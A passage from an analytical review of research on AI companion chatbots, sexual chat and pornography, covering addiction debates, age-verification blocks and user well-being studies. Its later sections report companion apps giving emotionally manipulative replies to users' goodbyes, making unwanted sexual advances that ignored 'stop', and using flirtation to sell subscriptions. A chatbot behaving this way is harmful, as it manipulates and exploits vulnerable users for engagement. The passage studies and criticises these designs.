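| Anger at a lost service | Subscribers are much angrier than free users; a refund largely settles the matter |

Withdrawal has the least support. Grief, anger and distress also follow the loss of a job or a pet, so their appearance on Reddit doesn't point specifically to addiction. People who spent more hours with something expected to mourn it more. A theory of withdrawal predicts this, but so does any theory of attachment. In the experiment with the cold companion, most people didn't pay for a companion and most saw it as a friend, yet they still expected to mourn, which counts against withdrawal as a full explanation. The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level on nearly every day until the data ended, but that period was less than four weeks, too short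 to show whether the reaction would fade.

Anger about money was common. Posts about refunds outnumbered posts about mental health by five to one. De Freitas and colleagues also found that 38% of negative posts contained a word such as "refund", "money" or "company", although their list included "rejection", which is not a financial term. A 2024 paper by Hanson and Bolthouse on the Reddit discussion takes its title from a comparison with *Grand Theft Auto* removing guns or cars, which sounds more like a customer's complaint than an expression of grief. Some subscribers reported getting refunds, but nobody seems to have checked whether they felt better afterwards.

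Still, mourning explains two reactions that a complaint about value for money does not. Free users protested that their companions' personalities had changed, and people expected to mourn a companion that had become more capable. Mourning also fits what users said before the removal. Laestadius et al. (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, found that users who depended on Replika, unlike people who depend on other technology, felt it had needs and emotions that they had to attend to. Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, an account of research on several years of Reddit discussions, describes users guiding their partners through system updates, a kind of care people don't usually give a video.

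Some users probably did mourn a particular partner, and a larger number were angry customers. Many were both, since a man who had paid $299.99 for lifetime access to a companion could miss her and also want a refund.

### When Pornhub blocked whole states

Louisiana's law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages took effect on 1 January 2023, and 24 more US states have since followed. Pornhub blocked everyone in nearly all of these states. Its largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open.

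Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google data to compare searches in states that introduced age checks with a synthetic control. This is a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the law, based on searches in states that had no such law. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around a state's block by hiding the user's location, rose by 23.6%. The preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), also reports a 4.3% rise in searches for "porn". The results held up across 3,200 estimates using different methods.

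Google scales each search term to its own peak, so a 48% rise in one can represent far fewer searches than a 51% fall in another. The first two figures therefore don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. A search for a VPN also doesn't show that anyone went on to use one.

Browsing records provide clearer evidence. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) analysed a panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose devices logged the time they spent on each site, even through a VPN. About half of the time that people had spent on the 25 largest pornography sites was on sites that never restricted access. The rest was on sites that did, and the researchers worked out what happened to that time.

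| What happened to the 50 affected hours | Hours |
|---|---|
| Continued on the same sites, mostly through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| No longer spent on pornography sites | 10 |

So most of the affected viewing did not move to other sites. People found a way back to the blocked site, and as much viewing time disappeared as moved elsewhere. These estimates cover the second month after a block and leave out private browsing. Also, 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. Brown and colleagues say they have no evidence on how the change affected anyone's welfare.

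### A difference in kind?

Researchers measured pornography viewers' browsing hours but Replika users' feelings, so the findings don't establish that the viewers moved on easily while Replika users grieved. Suppose a state has a million pornography viewers and 0.15% of them are distraught about a block, the same proportion as the share of Replika users who posted in the Replika communities. Those 1,500 people would look like everyone else in the browsing data. Some Replika users may likewise have calmly moved to another app, and they could easily be absent from the Reddit data.

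The losses also differed. A Pornhub user in a blocked state could get the same videos back in minutes with a VPN, but Replika users could not restore their companions that way because Luka had changed the app everywhere. A fairer comparison is Pornhub's earlier deletion of every video from unverified uploaders, which followed a newspaper column about child abuse material. A VPN could not bring those videos back. Brown and colleagues cite a study by Madio and colleagues, which found that users moved to competing sites. This suggests that many viewers will accept a substitute when the original is permanently gone, although this study too measured only traffic.

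An AI companion seems harder to replace than a pornography site. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of companions lost as China changed its AI rules, cites research on users who transferred a companion to another service and then doubted that it was the same companion. Someone who moves from Pornhub to XVideos may miss a favourite video but has no reason for a similar doubt. This doubt is the best evidence for a difference in kind, and it concerns what counts as a replacement rather than how much people suffer.

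After the February 2023 update, Replika still answered every message and users could still open the same account, but the character behaved differently towards them. The episode therefore does not show that responsiveness creates the bond. A lasting character could matter more than the system's responses, and viewers can become attached to a performer who has never answered them.

To separate the effects of responsiveness and a lasting character, researchers could ask four groups the mourning questions: regular users of a video site, of one favourite performer's videos, of an erotic chatbot that keeps no memory between sessions, and of a companion with memory. The groups would need to spend similar hours, because hours strongly predicted mourning. If responsiveness creates the bond, users of the chatbot without memory should expect to mourn it much more than viewers would mourn the video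 site. If a lasting character matters more, those two groups should hardly differ, and the performer's fans should expect to mourn more than the chatbot's users.

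## Reddit accounts of compulsive chatbot use

Some Reddit users describe chatbots they want to give up but can't, unlike the Replika users who posted in February 2023 after losing a companion they wanted to keep. Pearson and Curtis wrote in 2025 that no reliable source explained how or why people have sexual exchanges with AI, and suggested studying Reddit. Shen and colleagues have since analysed hundreds of accounts of compulsive chatbot use on Reddit. Only 23 concerned sex, but in a few of those, users compare chatbots directly with pornography.

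### From 794 entries to 334

The team used Google to find subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, where people discussed chatbot addiction, and chose 14. Software ranked each subreddit's posts by how closely they matched a query such as "addiction", and a researcher read the top 100 and discarded the irrelevant ones. The team also collected up to three of the most popular comments under each post. The resulting 794 entries were written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and April 2025.

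Three coders then labelled the entries by theme. They drew up the themes together from 50 entries, then coded another 85 independently. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.69, where 0 means coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree. Most disagreements were about people who discussed chatbot addiction in general without saying they had experienced it. The coders decided to keep only first-hand accounts, and kappa rose to 0.78 on the next 78 entries. If they would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.78 means they agreed on 89% of decisions.

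The coders divided the remaining 581 entries among themselves. In all, 334 entries met the stricter rule, and 197 of those described at least one symptom. A high kappa means that the coders read the posts in the same way, but the posters may still have described their own lives inaccurately. The 334 entries may also come from fewer than 334 people, because someone could write both a post and a comment.

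### Three types and an "AI Genie"

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the compulsive use to what they call the AI Genie phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with very little effort. It has three parts: chatbots offer practically unlimited topics, characters and conversations, users can shape the replies in great detail, and they only have to type a prompt. One user kept thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had started.

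This idea combines endless novelty with tailoring, and it applies to an image generator almost as well as to a companion with memory. It is close to the sceptics' view that AI erotica is a better search function, but it adds that a perfect search function is enough to cause problems, even if the user doesn't feel that anyone is answering.

The team sorted the entries into three types of addiction by how people related to the chatbot.

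| Type | Entries | What users described |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist Roleplay | 125 | Absorption in fictional worlds, often with several characters |
| Pseudosocial Companion | 86 | Emotional attachment to a chatbot as if it were a person |
| Epistemic Rabbit Hole | 13 | Compulsively asking questions and following up the answers |

The other 110 entries had no clear type. When an entry fitted both role-play and companionship, the coders discussed it and chose the main type. Loneliness came up in 23 companion entries and 8 role-play entries. Role-players more often mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life.

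The two groups also differed in what helped them stop, though the numbers are tiny. All four companion users who tried spending more time with real people found it helpful, but none of the three role-players who tried it did. Hobbies or other outlets such as writing, drawing and gaming helped role-players in 18 of 19 entries. One poster advised people whose role-play was sexual or romantic to read or write books and fan fiction instead. Some role-players apparently accept a static substitute, unlike the companion users who doubted that a transferred companion was still the same one.

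### Twenty-three entries about sex

Of the 334 entries, 23 (about 7%) are about compulsive sexual use. Shen and colleagues published paraphrases to protect the posters' privacy, so the exact wording is not the users' own. Four differences from pornography stand out in these accounts.

Users helped make the material. One treated Character.AI as a source of pornography, inventing characters, romancing them and building stories around them. Another wrote sexual stories with an AI model and found this addictive because it came close to simulating real life.

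Some posters also felt wanted. A user who described masturbating compulsively during chats remembered feeling included, as if they were there with the character. This difference is the hardest to explain on the search view, because a better search can find a more suitable video but can't make the viewer feel included in it. But people attached to a particular pornography performer may feel something similar, and nobody asked the posters about that.

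Precise customisation mattered too. One user compared it to having godlike power over a realistic world whose characters obeyed any rules the user set.

Finally, chatbots gave people access to uncommon themes. One user wanted a very specific interaction and got it from a chatbot, poorly written but available nowhere else. Another replied that they couldn't find what they wanted on pornography sites either, but admitted they might not be searching properly. Both comments fit the earlier calculation about libraries, in which a generator adds most for people with rare or very specific tastes.

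Shen and colleagues also list privacy as an attraction, since users can explore interests they would be embarrassed to reveal to another person. Pornography offers this too, because people can watch it without telling anyone. One user reinstalled an app in a doctor's waiting room, spent 25 minutes on a scene with an unconventional theme and enjoyed it, then felt guilty and deleted the app. This guilt could come from moral incongruence as easily as from a loss of control.

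The most detailed account of compulsive use that included sexual chats comes from a Character.AI user who started during a stressful, isolating job. The user said the sexually explicit chats made it harder to stop. The habit continued after the job ended, ruined the user's sleep and crowded out reading and writing. The user had deleted the app several times and reinstalled it whenever the urge came back. This person comes closer to meeting the criteria for CSBD than the Taiwanese man with five virtual lovers does, because the user repeatedly failed to quit and was clearly impaired. A clinician would still need to know how long the habit had lasted and how much of it was about sex.

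These accounts are also relevant to the prediction that a close match ends the search sooner. Some posters in the wider set got what they asked for and kept going, because each story gave them an idea for another. One couldn't resist the urge to try new ideas for prompts. Unlike a video, a role-play can always continue with another scene. But users who stopped once they got the scene they wanted would have had no reason to post about addiction.

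### Why sexual use is not a fourth type

Shen and colleagues did not make sexual use a separate type because they see it as something people do with a chatbot rather than a distinct way of relating to one. Sex can be part of a fictional adventure or of a relationship with a companion. They also ran a multiple correspondence analysis, which maps themes close together if they tend to occur in the same entries, and found that sexual content was not strongly linked to any of the three types.

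With only 23 entries, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate link. The coders assigned each entry one main attraction. Among the entries with a known type, they chose sexual gratification for only four, three about companions and one about role-play. Still, the decision seems sensible, because a man who writes sexual scenes with a dozen invented characters may need different help from a woman who has sex with one AI companion.

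However, the decision limits the comparison with pornography. The published symptom table is divided by type, so it doesn't show whether people in the sexual entries relapsed more often than others or felt worse when they stopped.

### The missing symptom

| Symptom | All 197 entries with symptoms | Role-play | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot dominates thoughts or behaviour | 55% | 66% | 47% |
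| Conflict with other activities | 32% | 34% | 33% |
| Trouble managing emotions | 24% | 17% | 36% |
| Relapse | 23% | 23% | 22% |
| Withdrawal | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| Use to change mood | 14% | 13% | 19% |
| Cognitive change, such as worse writing | 12% | 12% | 10% |

A few entries also mentioned personality change or dreams about relapsing. Shen and colleagues point out that the most common symptoms match Griffiths's components of addiction, but they used those components to guide the coding, which accounts for some of the match. They also define withdrawal broadly, as any negative emotion when someone can't use the chatbot, so it would include a person who simply missed a companion.

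The table has no row for tolerance, although it is one of Griffiths's six components and the coders knew to look for it. The worry about escalation is based largely on tolerance. Shen and colleagues saw some users mention spending more time with chatbots but did not observe the usual pattern of needing ever more time. One sexual entry describes use that escalated quickly, but the paraphrase does not say that the user had stopped responding to milder material.

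The team suggests that tolerance might take another form with chatbots. Users opened more conversations, used chatbots for more kinds of task or sought new kinds of support from them. The team cites research in which gamers rarely spoke of needing more time and instead talked about rewards, exploration or the story. The idea is interesting but makes the concept very loose. Someone who starts by asking a chatbot for recipes and later asks it to proofread letters has also broadened their use, and nobody would call that tolerance. To count as tolerance, the broader use would have to follow a weaker response to the original use.

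The lack of a row for tolerance is also weak evidence that tolerance doesn't occur. People chose what to write about, and no researcher asked them whether the same scene still had the same effect. Most of the Czech and Slovak men treated for compulsive online sex reported some tolerance, but they were answering an interviewer. The idea that erotic chat speeds up tolerance remains a prediction without support from this study.

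### What self-selected posts leave open

UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), a press release from the lead researcher's university, says the study suggests that the genie-like quality of chatbots "is fuelling AI addiction". This is a causal claim, but the study's only evidence for it is the posters' own explanations. Someone may use a chatbot heavily because they are lonely, yet sincerely believe that its design hooked them.

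The study can't show how common compulsive use is. The researchers searched for accounts of addiction, so they were unlikely to find users who were happy or who got bored and stopped. The search could have returned much the same posts whether one user in ten lost control or one in ten thousand.

The study also had no comparison group of pornography users, so it can't show that chatbots are harder to give up. One poster with a long history of pornography addiction warned that endless, customisable material would be ruinous, and Shen and colleagues suggest that existing pornography users may be especially prone to sexual use of chatbots. If so, self-selection could again explain a higher rate of problems among chatbot users. One of the clearest statements that a chatbot did more harm than pornography comes from someone who used it to look things up and reported brain fog that years of gaming,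 surfing and occasional pornography had never caused.

Reddit doesn't verify ages, and one entry mentions schoolwork, so some of the posters may be teenagers. That is another reason to be cautious about applying the results to adults.

A modest improvement would be to run the same search on pornography forums and give the same coders both sets of posts, with words that identify the medium removed where possible. Researchers could then compare how often people in each set mentioned relapse, withdrawal or tolerance. Interviewing adults who had struggled with both media would be better still, because each person could describe the differences. Both studies would cover only people with problems, but they would test the four differences that Shen and colleagues found only in passing.

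### Is chatbot addiction a condition of its own?

Shen and colleagues present their findings as evidence that chatbot addiction exists as a distinct phenomenon. They were partly responding to *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025), which questioned the whole idea. According to Vasiliu, that paper warned against treating ordinary behaviour as illness and found no convincing evidence of impaired control, distress or loss of functioning. The Reddit entries answer part of this critique, because they describe harms such as lost sleep and repeated failure to quit. But depression, maladaptive daydreaming or CSBD might explain those harms, so the entries don't establish a new disorder.

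A critical review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo supports the sceptics. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the team examined 12 studies of people's involvement with robots and chatbots, ten of them peer-reviewed, and compared what each had measured with strict definitions of attachment and addiction. In attachment theory, a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world and suffers when separated. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life or carrying on despite harm. The studies did not establish either attachment or a distinct addiction.

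One of the 12 was a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is not the same as having a secure base, and it is certainly not addiction. The user who felt included by a character during sex was describing company, which is not yet attachment by these definitions.

The review's original search records had not survived, so the researchers checked every source. They dropped two, added one they had overlooked and describe the final set as non-exhaustive. Readers therefore can't be sure that the 12 studies fairly represent the field. Most of the studies may not have measured all the criteria, so their lack of evidence does not show that nobody is attached or addicted. Dolan reports that the researchers see a wide spectrum of involvement rather than a single path from warm feelings to disorder.

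Vasiliu reaches a similar position from a clinical perspective. He treats problematic use, dependence and addiction as increasingly severe levels, but does not regard any of them as an established disorder. He provisionally suggests looking for loss of control, impaired functioning, emotional reliance and continued use despite known harm. Most of these signs resemble those of CSBD, but emotional reliance is an addition, and it could apply to someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night for comfort and never discusses sex.

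He also argues that chatbot use differs from other behavioural addictions because the reward comes through an individual conversation. But this is a difference between products, and different products can lead to the same disorder. Slot machines and horse races reward people in quite different ways, yet a clinician can diagnose gambling disorder in someone who can't stop betting on either.

The dispute matters less for erotica than for companionship, because a person who can't stop having sexual chats may already qualify for a diagnosis of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder (CSBD), whatever researchers decide about chatbot addiction. *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically* describes AI as a general-purpose technology. That makes a label like "ChatGPT addiction" imprecise, because it identifies the tool but not what the person does with it.

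### What the scales measure

Questionnaires for problematic chatbot use have the same difficulty. Vasiliu found at least seven, including the first four below. The last one below is a newer scale, which *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026) tested on 5,855 people.

| Scale | Items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, loss of control and impairment |
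| ChatGPT Use Scale | 8 | Reliance on ChatGPT for academic work |
| PUCAI-6 | 6 | Salience, loss of control, mood, tolerance, withdrawal and conflict |
| AI Chatbot Dependence scale | 8 | Reliance, including anxiety without access |
| AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence scale | 5 | Emotional dependence, apart from tasks or time spent |

None of these scales has a separate score for sexual use. The scale by Wei and colleagues comes closest to what a study of companion chatbots would need, because it measures emotional dependence separately from hours of use and practical use. But a person can depend emotionally on a chatbot without using it for erotica, or use it compulsively for erotica without feeling anything for the character.

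One reason for the gap is that researchers have mostly studied students. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, 20 of which sampled college or university students. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, also designed their questionnaire for Chinese college students. Researchers in this field often worry that people will stop thinking for themselves, which has little to do with sexual use of chatbots.

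Dagnino and colleagues sorted the definitions into compulsive behaviour, excessive reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. Eight studies gave no definition. They also found that the questionnaire items in many studies measured something other than what the study had defined. Six studies defined the problem as emotional dependence, but four of them measured compulsive behaviour and only one clearly measured emotional dependence. Researchers had also borrowed items from scales for smartphones, social media and, in one case, fast food.

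Borrowing questionnaires creates a circular argument, as Vasiliu also warns. If researchers replace the platform's name with "ChatGPT" in a questionnaire about social media addiction and find that some people score highly, they have not shown that heavy chatbot use works like an addiction. They assumed that it does when they chose the questions.

Mixing different problems in one score also makes it harder to tell who has difficulty stopping. One scale that Dagnino and colleagues criticise includes items about difficulty stopping, about a life filled with conversations with ChatGPT and about always preferring it for finding information. Two hypothetical users, Paul and Lena, answer these three items from 1 to 5. Paul has repeatedly failed to give up erotic chat, and scores 5 for difficulty stopping, 3 for conversations and 1 for information. Lena is a programmer who looks everything up with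 a chatbot and closes it at six, and she scores 1, 3 and 5. Both total 9, although only Paul has a problem.

Researchers comparing erotic chat with pornography would do better to use a scale for sexual behaviour, such as the CSBD-19, and ask separately which medium the person has trouble controlling. They could also measure what people do. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* describes a study in Bogotá in which young adults, under some conditions, found using AI tools more rewarding than money. A similar experiment could have adults who use both media choose repeatedly between time with one, time with the other and a small payment. A strong preference alone would not show compulsion, since Ruth, the invented hospital worker, might turn down a good deal of money for her evening scenes because she enjoys them. The researchers could then ask each volunteer to give up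 erotic chat for one fortnight and pornography for another, in random order, and count the lapses.

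## Companion apps designed to keep users talking

Someone who lapses during a fortnight without erotic chat might do so partly because of how the company designed the app. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when people talk for longer and come back more often. Pornography sites have much the same incentive but fewer ways to act on it, whereas a chatbot can, for example, reply when a user says goodbye.

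### Ways to hold a user

A companion can start a sexual exchange itself. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, quote a Replika user whose companion offered blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message because it "missed me". An app can also message someone who has closed it. A video site could send a notification too, but it couldn't ask about something the user had mentioned in conversation, such as yesterday's job interview.

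A companion can also seem hurt. In 2025, Character.AI users shared screenshots of a warning that people deleting their accounts would lose, among other things, the love they had shared with the characters. The company wrote this fixed warning itself, so it is better evidence of intent than anything a model generates in a chat.

Memory gives people a reason to return to the same companion and something to lose if they leave, but it doesn't always work well. Some Replika reviewers complained that their companion flirted with them after they had mentioned a boyfriend, and one wrote that it learned only the user's name.

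Some apps reward people for coming back. xAI's animated companion Ani, released in 2025, reportedly kept a score of its affection for the user. Users said that friendly conversation raised the score and that higher levels unlocked more revealing outfits. Replika also has levels, and one reviewer objected to sexual talk on the second day, at level 4. A system like Ani's makes people spend time before they reach the more revealing content, while a first-time visitor to a video site can go straight to the most explicit clip.

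These examples show what companies have built, but not whether it keeps anyone talking.

### What happens after a goodbye

The best evidence on that concerns what happens when users leave a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since they can just close the app. They searched 25,658 conversations with three chatbots for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". About 13% of the conversations contained one. The share was higher among long conversations and exceeded half among some of the longest.

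The team then tested six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, the team sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, starting a new account or conversation each time so that nothing would carry over. None of the 1,200 farewells came from a human user who was leaving, although the team calls them "real" in the abstract. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they agreed closely.

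| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31.2%.

The figure also depends on what counts as manipulative. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, along the lines of "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say out of politeness. Without that category, at least 24.6% of replies from the five apps would still count, including pleas not to abandon the chatbot and role-play in which it physically stopped the user from leaving.

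It is less clear whether companies designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. A possessive mafia boss who grabs the user's arm is behaving as he would in a romance novel. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from developers' instructions, from training a model to keep people engaged or from some side effect of training. Whatever the cause, a company that earns more from longer conversations has little reason to prevent such replies.

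To measure the effect on people, the team ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then sent a goodbye the researchers had written. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then keep chatting for up to ten more minutes or press a prominent button to end the conversation.

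| Jessie's reply | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |

All five replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent after the hint. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote again after a plain goodbye. The hint kept people in the chat 82 seconds longer. Some of its effect arose because people who wanted to hear the one more thing had to write back.

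Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In every manipulative condition, some of the extra messages came from people who were angry and wrote back to protest, but anger did not make them stay longer. Guilt explained none of the effect, though it may matter for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

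These effects are too small to explain heavy use by themselves. Suppose someone has three conversations a day, says goodbye in half of them and gets a manipulative reply 37.4% of the time. That makes about four such replies a week, which would add about three minutes in total if each added 44 seconds, the average across the five tactics. Even if all 21 conversations ended with the hint, they would add less than half an hour a week, compared with the three extra hours that the invented Daniel spent on erotic chat. The effect could be much larger if a delayed goodbye led into a new scene, but a single session with paid strangers can't show whether that happens. The experiment also didn't involve erotica, where an unfinished scene might be harder to leave than small talk with Jessie.

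In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 for the grabbed arm, 70 for the plea, 46 for a neutral reply and 43 for the hint. The hint, which held people longest, therefore put them off no more than a neutral reply did, so a company would lose little by keeping it.

### Unwanted advances on Replika

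A chatbot can turn a conversation sexual without being asked, as some Character.AI users have complained. For example, it might offer nude pictures to a user who describes a bad day.

Namvarpour and colleagues looked for escalation of this kind in 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika posted on Google Play between 2017 and 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews, used software to pick out 35,105 negative ones, and had GPT-3.5 flag complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour. Human annotators read the 1,040 flagged reviews and kept 800.

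| What the reviewer complained about | Reviews, out of 800 |
|---|---|
| Repeated advances despite the user's discomfort | 177 |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for the user's own | 106 |
| Flirting that led to a subscription offer | 93 |
| Settings or commands that failed to stop it | 85 |
| Sexual talk very early on | 79 |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 |
| Unwanted behaviour, with no further detail | 317 |

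Some reviews fall into more than one row. Several reviewers had typed "stop" or downvoted the messages, to no effect. One still received advances after choosing the "brother" setting to avoid them.

Some cases are less clear. One reviewer had paid for the romantic partner setting but still found the companion's sexual role-play aggressive. The reviewer had asked for romance, but not for everything that followed. Similarly, in a long erotic scene, the user may often agree to the general direction while the chatbot's replies determine how far and how fast the scene escalates.

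The timing of the complaints suggests that Luka's decisions affected how many there were. In September 2022, Replika's female avatars began sending erotic selfies. Male avatars followed in December, when complaints peaked at 2.97% of that month's reviews (one passage of the article misprints the year as 2023). Complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted erotic role-play in February 2023. But press coverage may have prompted some of the reviews, and the study did not compare Replika with any other app.

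The 93 complaints about subscriptions are the clearest evidence of a company selling intimacy in stages. Users described flirtation, then a blurred picture, then a request for payment. Webcam performers also flirt in public and charge for private shows, but people visit webcam sites for sexual content. Replika was listed under "Health and Fitness" in the app stores, and some of these reviewers had wanted a friend or someone to confide in.

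The reviews can't show how common unwanted advances were, because most users never write a review and GPT-3.5 may have missed some complaints. The sample is also not purely adult, since 21 of the 800 reviewers said they were minors. The study covers only people who objected. Users who wanted erotica may have welcomed the same behaviour, or been led into stronger material without minding enough to complain.

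That last group matters for research on tolerance. If a chatbot introduced each new element of a man's role-play and he went along with it, he might have been just as happy with the milder scenes he started with. Researchers could use chat logs to see who raised the intensity each time, which makes escalation easier to study with chatbots than with most pornography.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Designs that keep people talking matter most if long conversations do harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do by asking 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers came from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

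The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person personal topics (such as what they felt grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how history shaped technology) or a free choice of topic. At the end, participants answered questions about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

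The trial gives good evidence that design affects how long people talk. People given the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Speaking may take longer than typing and reading, which could explain the gap between voice and text but not the gap between the two voices. The engaging chatbot didn't use guilt, affection levels or a paywall.

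It gives weaker evidence about how the extra time affects people. The table shows regression coefficients, adjusted for each person's starting score. A positive coefficient means a higher score at the end.

| Outcome | More time per day | Neutral voice instead of text | Engaging voice instead of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Time with other people | −0.05 | No clear difference | +0.03, possibly chance |
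| Emotional dependence | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not randomise how long people talked beyond the five-minute minimum, so people whose month was going badly may have chosen to talk for longer. Loneliness at the start was also a far stronger predictor of loneliness at the end (coefficient 0.88) than time spent talking.

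The voice results are some evidence that a more engaging product need not be worse for people. Among people who talked for the same amount of time, users of either voice ended up less dependent than users of text. However, the voices changed how long people talked, so this comparison loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. The advantage was also smaller among people who talked for longer, and the heaviest users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

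People with personal topics became slightly lonelier (0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06) than people who could talk about anything.

Even heavy users in this trial spent little time on ChatGPT by the standards of companion apps. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, whereas the Taiwanese man with five virtual lovers spent about two hours. More than 70% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Those who had used one ended the trial more dependent on ChatGPT than the others, perhaps because of habits they already had.

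Fang and colleagues' trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could account for the slight average declines in loneliness and in time with other people over the month. The trial also had no sexual condition, so it provides little direct evidence about erotic chat, but its method of randomly varying one feature at a time would suit a study of the subject.

### Character.AI users over a year

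Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, a total of 4,664 sessions. Their paper, *The Rise of AI Companions*, shares its title with the Elon University survey.

Only 11.8% of the users studied gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, though 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, with a coefficient of −0.48, compared with −0.47 for being single in the same analysis. The link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among people who used chatbots for companionship intensively or shared more about themselves.

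More intense chatbot use overall went with higher well-being (0.27). The intensity score combined time, the number of chatbots and how attached people felt to them. Hours of use alone are therefore a poor guide to who is unhappy. Someone who confides in a companion for half an hour a night may be worse off than someone who writes adventure stories for two hours.

Press coverage made the results sound more alarming. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reported that intense use among people with small social networks went with poor well-being. In the published model, people with fewer close friends and relatives reported lower well-being overall, but more intense use among them went with higher well-being. That association was stronger than among people with many close contacts. PhillyVoice also quotes one of the researchers as saying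 that people often feel lonelier when they engage with AI, but the paper acknowledges that its data can't establish cause.

In the team's later study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later (0.43), and were more likely to still be using them at all.

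How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, but there was an indirect link. People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Multiplying the two steps gives about −0.02, a very small link.

The researchers interpret the pattern as displacement. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. A woman who had recently moved to a new city might have seen fewer friends, felt worse and talked to a chatbot more, all because of the move. Also, 63% of people did not answer the second survey, which might have changed the result in either direction.

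Adding the remaining direct link of −0.06, which could be due to chance, brings the total to around −0.08, close to the correlation of about −0.1 between pornography use and satisfaction. The similarity may well be a coincidence, since the studies measured different outcomes and only the Stanford one adjusted for how people felt a year earlier. But these figures give no reason to think that companion chatbots are many times worse than pornography.

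Neither Stanford study isolated sexual use. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68% of the donated sessions, but the team did not test whether people who did more of it were worse off. In the later study, under 4% of continuing users described their chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner, too few for a useful separate analysis. The results therefore do not show whether sexual use is the part of companion use associated with lower well-being, or whether it is harmless and confiding matters more.

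### Erotica without the hooks

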